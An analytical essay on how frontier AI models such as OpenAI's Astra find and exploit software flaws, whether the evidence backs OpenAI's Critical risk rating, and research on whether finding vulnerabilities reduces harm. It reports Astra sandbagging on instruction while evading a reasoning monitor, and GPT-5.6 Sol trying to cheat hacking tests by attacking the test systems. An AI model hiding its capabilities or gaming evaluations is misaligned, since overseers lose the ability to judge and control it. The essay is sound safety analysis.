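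Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, but nearly all relied on the same two flaws, so the evidence is narrower than it first appears. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two flaws. Across both tests, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Claude Opus 4.6 exploited one, and did so unreliably. This is still a large improvement, since an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw.

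When outside testers tried an early version of the model, it failed to find any new exploit in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

In May Anthropic gave another reason for keeping models like this private: no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. A bug count doesn't show whether safeguards are strong enough. Anthropic later released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block hacking tasks. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

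### OpenAI's two conditions

OpenAI did have a written threshold for hacking. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of these conditions:

- **Zero-day condition:** "without human intervention", the model can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **Whole-attack condition:** "given only a high level desired goal", the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets".

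When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached this level, it explained that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This is close to the zero-day condition, so OpenAI apparently considered that one met. But the explanation is looser, because it leaves out "critical" and "all severity levels" and could cover a model that needs occasional correction from a person, which the condition does not allow.

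OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would make such decisions by running automated tests with pass marks set in advance, having experts investigate further where necessary, and then using "holistic judgment". In Astra's system card, OpenAI gave pass marks for its biology tests, such as 31% on a set of virology questions. It gave none for the hacking tests, so outsiders can't tell what scores would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

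The main evidence was as follows.

| Test | Astra's result | Were the flaws zero-days? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | No | V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine |
| Newer V8 set | Ran code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol | No, but Astra also used two zero-days | V8 |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | All but one | Software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally |
| Browser | Broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer | Yes | Official stable release |
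| Operating system | Went from an ordinary account to full control | Yes | Hardened configuration |

### Tests with known flaws

Before testing Astra, OpenAI retired two tests it had used to assess the High level, its internal capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. A saturated test can still confirm that a model has reached High, but it can't show how far beyond High the model has gone. OpenAI also replaced a test called VulnLMP with newer tests and experts' assessments.

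Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The test supplies a known flaw and its fix, so the score is evidence that Astra can write exploits, but not that it can find zero-days. Contamination weakens even this evidence. On one task, Astra succeeded by recalling a flaw other than the assigned one, which doesn't show what it can do with a flaw it has never seen.

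OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again managed to run its own code by exploiting far more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of its ability, although 20 flaws in one engine is a small sample.

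During these tests, Astra also found two V8 zero-days and used them in its exploits, although the tasks concerned known flaws. It could not have relied on memory, as it did in the ExploitBench example, because these flaws weren't public. But Astra found them incidentally, so we can't infer from them how often it would succeed if asked to look for zero-days in V8.

Most of OpenAI's tests supplied the target's source code, which attackers often lack. SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, did not supply it. It uses 262 program files built from 19 private programs, so the answers should not be in any model's training data. Astra fully solved 99.2% of them in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result suggests that keeping source code secret would not hinder Astra much, although working out what a program does is only part of attacking it.

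### Sandbox Bench

Sandbox Bench is OpenAI's set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses in its internal systems. The targets are runtimes (which run other programs), parsers (which read files) and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. A model has to break each one and retrieve a hidden value.

Astra succeeded on four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies, for a total of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only one runtime.

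This is OpenAI's best evidence that Astra can exploit zero-days in more than a few programs. It is weaker evidence about hardened systems. OpenAI doesn't depend on this software to contain a model, because an attacker who breaks a runtime still has to get through the further barriers OpenAI puts around it, including hardened virtual machines. Astra also failed on 12 of the 22 targets.

### A browser and an operating system

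The most important evidence came from long attempts to hack widely used, hardened software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common research tools. Astra could search the web and direct up to 64 other AI agents.

Experts from OpenAI supervised these attempts only to keep them safe and to check the results. They were not allowed to suggest ideas, point the model at a promising part of the program or stop it from pursuing dead ends, as people often do in ordinary research with AI.

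After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. If someone opened a particular file in the browser, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official stable version. This took another 12 hours.

In less than 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in the operating system and built an exploit that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the exploit combined several flaws, but wrote in the system card that it used one. The exploit is equally useful to an attacker either way, but the number of flaws affects how difficult it was to build.

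These two results support "without human intervention" well, although the experts had to point out the missing protections in the browser. This was a small correction, since an attacker would also notice that an exploit didn't work on the real browser and could tell the model to try again.

OpenAI withheld the names of both products while their makers worked on fixes. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't judge how well protected the products were.

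### Irregular's results on FrontierCyber

OpenAI also had Irregular test Astra. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the largest of its tests, which uses real phones, routers, databases and other software. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. In one challenge, the model starts as a phone app with no special permissions and has to copy a file from the phone's Downloads folder. In another, it has to build a website that runs the model's code when a browser opens it.

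Irregular argues that ordinary bug hunting is a poor way to compare models because the results depend on the choice of software, the tools and luck. A model may also find a flaw in code that no system runs. FrontierCyber avoids these problems by giving every model the same system, the same goal and the same starting position. A model succeeds only if it retrieves a hidden value that proves it reached the goal.

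Since nobody knows the solutions in advance, Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge will be. It considers, for example, how thoroughly people have already searched the software for flaws, how strong its defences are and how many exploits an attacker would probably have to combine. It then sorts the challenges into four bands. Irregular reported these results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol:

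| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so the predictions were imperfect. They were even worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Irregular accepts that individual predictions can be wrong and advises looking at the whole set of challenges. The total of 86 against 34 doesn't depend on the bands, so it is more reliable than any comparison between them.

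The Elite result is also based on only seven challenges. A model that could solve one in five challenges of that difficulty would still fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). So Irregular's result shows that Astra doesn't routinely solve Elite challenges, but it may still be able to solve some.

Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and databases. One let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. But Irregular also reported that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

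### Whether the results conflict

OpenAI reported that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular did not see it break into any fully hardened target. These findings can both be true because the companies tested different things in different ways.

Irregular and OpenAI tested Astra on different targets. Irregular's challenges cover many kinds of system, and it hasn't published which ones it counts as fully hardened. In the browser attack it describes in most detail, Irregular had turned off the sandbox around web content, so Astra would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox and take over an ordinary user's browser. OpenAI left the sandbox on in its test, and Astra escaped it.

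The budgets may also have differed. Astra spent 41 hours on OpenAI's browser, with web access and dozens of agents available. Irregular sets a limit for each challenge and ran its tests without access to the public internet. It hasn't published the limits it used for Astra, but any limit under 29 hours would have made OpenAI's browser result a failure.

The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Most people would probably call the official release of a major browser hardened if all its protections were on. "Fully hardened" suggests a stricter standard, perhaps that the system's owner has also removed unnecessary features and tightened the settings. Neither company defines its term, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's two targets would have met Irregular's standard.

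If they would have, the results most likely differ because OpenAI gave Astra more time and help. That would favour OpenAI's conclusion, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and a serious attacker could wait two days. If they wouldn't have, Irregular's result shows that some defences still hold, and OpenAI's case depends on a fairly weak meaning of "hardened".

### From two systems to "many"

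Two systems are not "many" in the usual sense. OpenAI wrote that its experts supervised "several" long attempts on real targets, but it described only the browser and the operating system. If Astra failed on other targets, the two successes are less impressive.

Even two successes in two attempts would leave a lot of uncertainty, especially because OpenAI didn't choose its targets at random. With two random targets, Astra would succeed on both about 5% of the time if it could break into only 22% of such systems (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

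But "many" refers to a number of systems, not a share of them, so OpenAI doesn't need to show that Astra usually succeeds. If the world has a thousand hardened critical systems and Astra can break into 22% of them, it can break into 220, which is surely many.

OpenAI could also argue that a model that can break into browsers and operating systems should be able to break into most other systems, because they are among the most closely studied software in the world. This is plausible, but success on a system that looks difficult is not a reliable sign of success on one that looks easier. In Irregular's tests, Astra did worse on the Medium challenges than on the Hard ones, even though experts expected the Medium ones to be easier.

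Astra also exploited zero-days in V8, in most of the ten Sandbox Bench targets it broke, and in several of Irregular's real systems. These results are good evidence that it can do so in "many" systems, but weaker evidence that it can do so in many hardened ones, because some of the targets were missing protections or were never meant to be the main barrier.

The "critical" part of the condition is the least tested. OpenAI's published results don't include tests on any power station, hospital or payment system. All three probably use a major operating system, so an exploit for it matters to them, but they also use specialised equipment that OpenAI didn't test.

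OpenAI's evidence therefore shows that Astra can develop zero-day exploits without human help, at least sometimes against strong defences. Whether that covers "many hardened real-world critical systems" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase.

### What zero-days leave untested

A model could meet the zero-day condition without being able to plan an attack. In OpenAI's long attempts, a person chose the product and told Astra to find and exploit flaws in it. The whole-attack condition requires the model to devise a new strategy itself.

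The most relevant evidence in the system card came from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts and solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. This is good evidence that Astra can complete an attack. But Irregular didn't report whether any of Astra's strategies were new, and a model can succeed on many networks by combining old methods sensibly.

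Astra's later success on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network also supports OpenAI's case. But that test had no active defenders and a fairly specific goal, so some doubt remains about the whole-attack condition.

None of this refutes OpenAI's conclusion, because a model has to meet only one of the conditions to be rated Critical. But the rating does not prove that Astra can attack a well-defended company from start to finish, although someone who read only the rating could easily assume it does.

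### OpenAI's case for caution

OpenAI began to act before it had most of this evidence. When it announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it had only a few days of preliminary tests.

This claim is much easier to support than the one OpenAI made in September. To show that Astra meets the threshold, OpenAI has to show that results on two systems are good evidence about many. But even a few zero-day exploits in well-protected software can make it a realistic possibility that Astra meets the threshold, which is enough to show that OpenAI can't rule it out.

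OpenAI has good reasons to act on the easier claim. It treats any test result as a minimum, since someone with better tools or more time might get more out of the model. Its 2025 framework calls for work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has. Too much caution would lose OpenAI some time and money, but with too little, someone may use the model for a destructive attack before the company can respond.

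A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it held back in its hacking tests. But it is another reason not to rely too heavily on a model's failures, including those on the Elite challenges, as evidence of what it can't do.

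Caution has drawbacks, however. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs.

The safeguards also limit defenders. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of defensive tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove a flaw was real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits will prevent some legitimate work by companies and government agencies. Defenders without special access may therefore have to fix flaws without knowing which ones are dangerous.

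These drawbacks seem acceptable for a model that can break into a fully protected browser in two days, even if it falls slightly short of the threshold's exact wording. Caution supports the decision to strengthen safeguards, but it doesn't make the claim that Astra "meets" the threshold more accurate. OpenAI could have kept the August wording and taken the same precautions.

As models saturate more tests, it becomes harder to rule anything out, so a company that always relies on "cannot rule out" would give nearly every new model the highest rating. The public could then learn little from the rating about which models are the most dangerous.

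### From exploits to a catastrophe

The reason zero-day exploits appear in OpenAI's threshold at all is its threat model. The company's framework is about severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In Astra's system card it used three scenarios to plan its safeguards:

- **Worm:** an attacker develops an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system.
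- **Infrastructure:** an attacker disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- **Finance:** an attacker breaks into international financial systems, with consequences costing billions of dollars.

For each one, OpenAI considered whether Astra would make it easier to discover vulnerabilities, develop reliable exploits, combine the steps of an attack and keep an intrusion going. The bug-finding results are direct evidence about discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They provide partial evidence about combining steps, because the browser attack needed more than one exploit, but no evidence about keeping an intrusion going.

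An attacker who wanted to cut off a region's electricity could use an exploit like Astra's browser exploit to get onto an engineer's laptop, if the engineer opened a malicious file. An exploit like its operating system one could give the attacker full control of a computer where they already had an ordinary account. They would still have to reach the network that controls the power stations, understand the equipment, avoid detection and cause a failure that the operators couldn't quickly reverse. Finding another hundred browser flaws wouldn't show whether Astra could help with any of these remaining steps.

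The worm scenario is closer to what the tests measured, but the browser attack needs someone to open a file and the operating-system attack needs access to the computer, so neither could spread by itself. One of the database exploits that Astra wrote for Irregular is closer to a worm because an attacker could use it over a network, but Irregular didn't test whether Astra could make it spread.

OpenAI had to judge that working exploits could lead to harm on this scale, based on what it thinks attackers would do with them, because no count of vulnerabilities showed this. That judgement may well be right, since zero-days are scarce and defenders have no fix to install. But it depends on OpenAI's threat model, and someone with a different one could accept all of Astra's scores and still disagree about the danger.

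The scores also don't measure uplift directly. OpenAI and Irregular mostly compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Attacks could therefore become cheaper, but the comparison doesn't measure how much Astra would add to what a particular criminal gang or government can already do.

OpenAI's threat model also includes harm that a model causes without a malicious user. This risk depends on what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. To test this, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the better hacker of the two, never did.

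## Whether more vulnerabilities found means more or less harm

Mozilla treated the 271 flaws that an AI model found in Firefox as good news because it had fixed them, while Anthropic saw the model's ability to find flaws as a reason to restrict it. Both reactions make sense, since finding a flaw can lead to a fix or to an attack.

The argument that finding flaws makes people safer has four premises:

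1. The supply of flaws is limited, so fixing some leaves noticeably fewer.
2. Attackers would otherwise find the same flaws.
3. Someone fixes the flaws.
4. Users install the fixes before attackers act.

### Rescorla's case against disclosure

Rescorla made an early challenge to this argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), which compared two ways that a flaw can come to light. In one, a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw and the software's maker publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into computers whose owners haven't installed the fix. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it in secret until someone notices. The maker then publishes a fix, and attackers break into unpatched computers just as in the first case.

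So when the researcher gets there first, she prevents only the secret attacks. If she had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would have found the flaw and there would have been no attacks at all. In Rescorla's model, telling the maker reduces the expected harm only if:

p × (S + P) > P

Here p is the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw independently, S is the harm from secret attacks, and P is the harm from public attacks after the announcement.

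As an invented example, suppose secret attacks would cost $1 million and public attacks $4 million. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if p is above 80% (4 ÷ 5). If people installed fixes so quickly that public attacks cost only $250,000, disclosure would be worthwhile if p were above 20% (0.25 ÷ 1.25).

Rescorla expected secret attacks to be fairly limited, because a widespread attack would soon attract attention. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, one reader objected that a worm could spread across the internet before anyone knew which flaw it exploited. S could then be much larger than P, and disclosure would be worthwhile even if p were low.

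### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

Rescorla estimated p by checking whether people were running out of flaws to find. If a program has 100 flaws and people find 50 of them during its lifetime, the chance of someone finding any particular flaw is about half. If the supply is practically endless, the chance is close to zero. A falling rate of discovery would suggest that the supply is limited.

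He took his data from ICAT, a vulnerability database run by NIST. He found no statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He then analysed all 1,391 flaws together, which he knew would exaggerate any decline. Even then, it took about two and a half years for half of the flaws to be found.

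Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, concluded that if Rescorla was right, the supply of security bugs was practically inexhaustible. It used a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code. A product with 30 million lines would then have about 10,000, and fixing a few hundred would make little difference.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, objected to Rescorla's data. ICAT omitted many flaws and often had the wrong date for when a flaw entered a program, because people who report flaws tend to test only the latest version. Rescorla also had no measure of how many people were searching, and if twice as many people find the same number of flaws, each flaw has become harder to find. But Ozment accepted that the dating errors make flaws seem to run out faster than they do, so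 correcting them would strengthen Rescorla's case.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), collected better data on OpenBSD. They searched its source-code history by hand to find out when each flaw had appeared. People had reported 140 flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of these were already present at the start. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. A model fitted to the data suggested that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws, which would leave about 42:

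87 ÷ 0.676 − 87 ≈ 42

So the supply of flaws was shrinking, but slowly. The median lifetime of the older flaws was at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD is a favourable case, because its developers put unusual effort into security. Ozment and Schechter, like Rescorla, couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline could reflect a loss of interest.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code generally fell, though the newest versions may look better than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws. Newly written code did not become consistently safer. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, had earlier found no evidence that the rate of security fixes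 was falling in Mozilla's software or in two widely used web servers. A program can need as many fixes as ever while its old code improves, because developers keep adding new flaws.

All these estimates also depend on the search methods of the time. A new method can find flaws that the old ones missed, such as the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. The estimate of 42 remaining flaws covered only those that people using 2005 methods would eventually have reported, and these may have been a small part of the flaws present.

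### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

Attackers rarely let anyone compare the flaws they keep secret with those that others find, but RAND obtained data on a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. They then used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live. This let them include flaws that were still secret when the study ended.

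The exploits and the flaws they used lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Other people had typically found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection within a year. That share was 0.87% within 90 days, and 40% when the researchers treated all 14 years as one period.

Ablon (2017) cautioned in a talk that the study compared private data with public data, when comparing several private collections would be ideal. If two criminal gangs had secretly found the same flaw, RAND would not have counted it as a rediscovery, so the true overlap could be higher.

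In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris got higher figures from a different kind of data. They examined more than 2,600 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and found that 12.7% had been reported by at least two independent parties. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, they had counted some duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing system, as well as repeated reports from the same person. Removing these lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

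The two studies don't necessarily conflict. People who report bugs to Google often search the same popular products with similar tools, so they are likely to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who write secret exploits look for different flaws and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues may also have missed people who would have found a flaw later, because there is little reason to report a flaw again once the software's maker has fixed it. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

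If p is 40%, RAND's 14-year figure, and every rediscoverer is an attacker, disclosure reduces harm only if secret attacks would do at least one and a half times as much damage as public ones. If p is 12.7%, they would have to do about seven times as much.

AI probably raises p. If thousands of people run similar models on the same code, many of them will find the same flaws, and Anthropic has already noticed more overlap between separate searches. This strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws quickly and weakens the case for governments to keep them secret for spying. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. That argument relies on rediscovery rates from before AI models could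 find flaws.

### Whether someone fixes the flaws

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the main limit on software security used to be how quickly people could find flaws, but was now how quickly they could check, disclose and fix them. By then, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had yet to report.

Companies can move faster when they are fixing their own code. Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security to business customers, and within three weeks people had used the model Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Neither figure shows what share of the known flaws was fixed.

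A slow fix does little harm while the flaw stays secret, because users are about as safe as they were before anyone found it. The danger rises if the details leak, if an attacker finds the same flaw, or if the finder publishes it at a set deadline. Suppose a project receives 30 serious reports a month but can fix only 10. If the finders keep strictly to their deadlines, about 20 flaws a month will eventually become public without a fix, and a longer deadline would only delay this.

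### Whether users get the fix in time

A fix protects the people who install it but can show attackers how to harm those who haven't. In 2004 Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers studied patches to discover the flaws the patches fixed. AI models can now do this, as Xiao and colleagues showed with Firefox.

Defenders used to have some time because exploits took a while to write. In RAND's collection of exploits, the median time from finding a flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, and a tenth took more than 90 days. Axios reports that this work can take only hours with Mythos Preview.

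Some products receive updates much more slowly than this. In a separate report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons, RAND found that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Suppose both use the same open-source library and its maintainers publish a fix. If updates come at regular intervals, the fix will wait an average of 10 days for the next phone update and 89 days for the next control-system update. An attacker who needs 22 days to write an exploit will usually be too late to attack the phones but in time to attack the control systems. An attacker who needs one day can usually attack both. Attackers have even longer when owners put off installing updates.

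Rescorla cites earlier research showing that break-ins are fairly rare when only a description of a flaw is public, but rise sharply once attackers have a ready-made tool for exploiting it. A model that turns descriptions into exploits could make that rise happen sooner.

These results show what attackers could do, but they don't show how quickly attackers have acted. To measure that, researchers need the date of the first real attack on each flaw, and victims may never discover that attack. Establishing AI's role is even harder, because attackers who use a flaw that Mythos Preview found may have studied the fix, found the flaw with their own model, or known about it for years.

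### Why defenders might gain

If developers find and remove a flaw before they release their code, they don't have to announce it, users don't have to install a patch, and attackers have no patch to study. In Rescorla's formula, P falls to zero, so removing the flaw reduces harm if there is any chance that an attacker would have found and used it. Rescorla limited his argument to the routine publication of flaws of familiar kinds. He thought finding flaws might still be worthwhile if companies could fix them without revealing them.

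There seems to be plenty of room for this kind of improvement, since Shi and colleagues found that new code was not reliably safer than old code. Defenders also have some advantages. They have the source code, they know what the program is supposed to do, and some had access to Mythos Preview before the public did. A company that runs its software on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

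Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much more secure in the long run, but warns of new risks while people find flaws faster than they fix them. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the optimistic part. Still, the argument about unreleased code is strong, and it doesn't depend on how quickly users install updates.

### Why attackers might gain

Much of the world's software is already in use, and searching new code for flaws does not make it safer. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the product's maker no longer issues updates. An AI model can find such flaws as easily as any others, but nobody will fix them.

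They also describe flaws that developers removed by accident when they rewrote part of a program. People who still use an older version remain at risk. A developer who scans only the latest version won't find these flaws, but an attacker can find them by scanning an older one.

Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all, a point Rescorla credits to earlier work by Anderson. If a program has 100 usable flaws and its maker fixes 90, an attacker can still get in with any of the other 10. But fixing the 90 still helps, because an attacker who searches at random will take about ten times as long to find the first usable flaw.

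AI could therefore make some people safer and others less safe. Someone whose browser updates itself every few weeks will probably benefit when vulnerabilities are found faster. A hospital that relies on a scanner whose maker has gone out of business may be worse off, because attackers will have better tools and nobody will be fixing the scanner's software.

### The same count with opposite results

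In a simple example with invented numbers, a company's software has 100 flaws. If nobody searches for them, attackers will find 10 and use each one to break into 50 customers' computers, for a total of 500 break-ins.

Instead, the company uses an AI tool that finds all 100 flaws and publishes a fix for each. Attackers study the fixes and build exploits for 40 of the flaws. If most customers install the fixes within days, each exploit leads to 5 break-ins, or 200 in total. If customers take months, each leads to 30 break-ins, or 1,200 in total. The search prevents 300 break-ins in the first case and adds 700 in the second.

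The tool scores 100 vulnerabilities in both cases. The model behind it would also get the same result on a capability test, so it would fall on the same side of most companies' danger thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider how a model helps defenders as well as attackers, and some companies mention this in their frameworks. Meta's threshold for zero-days comes closest to including it, because it depends on whether a model can exploit flaws before defenders can find and patch them. But it does not cover how long customers take to install a patch, which was the only difference between the case with 200 break-ins and the case with 1,200.
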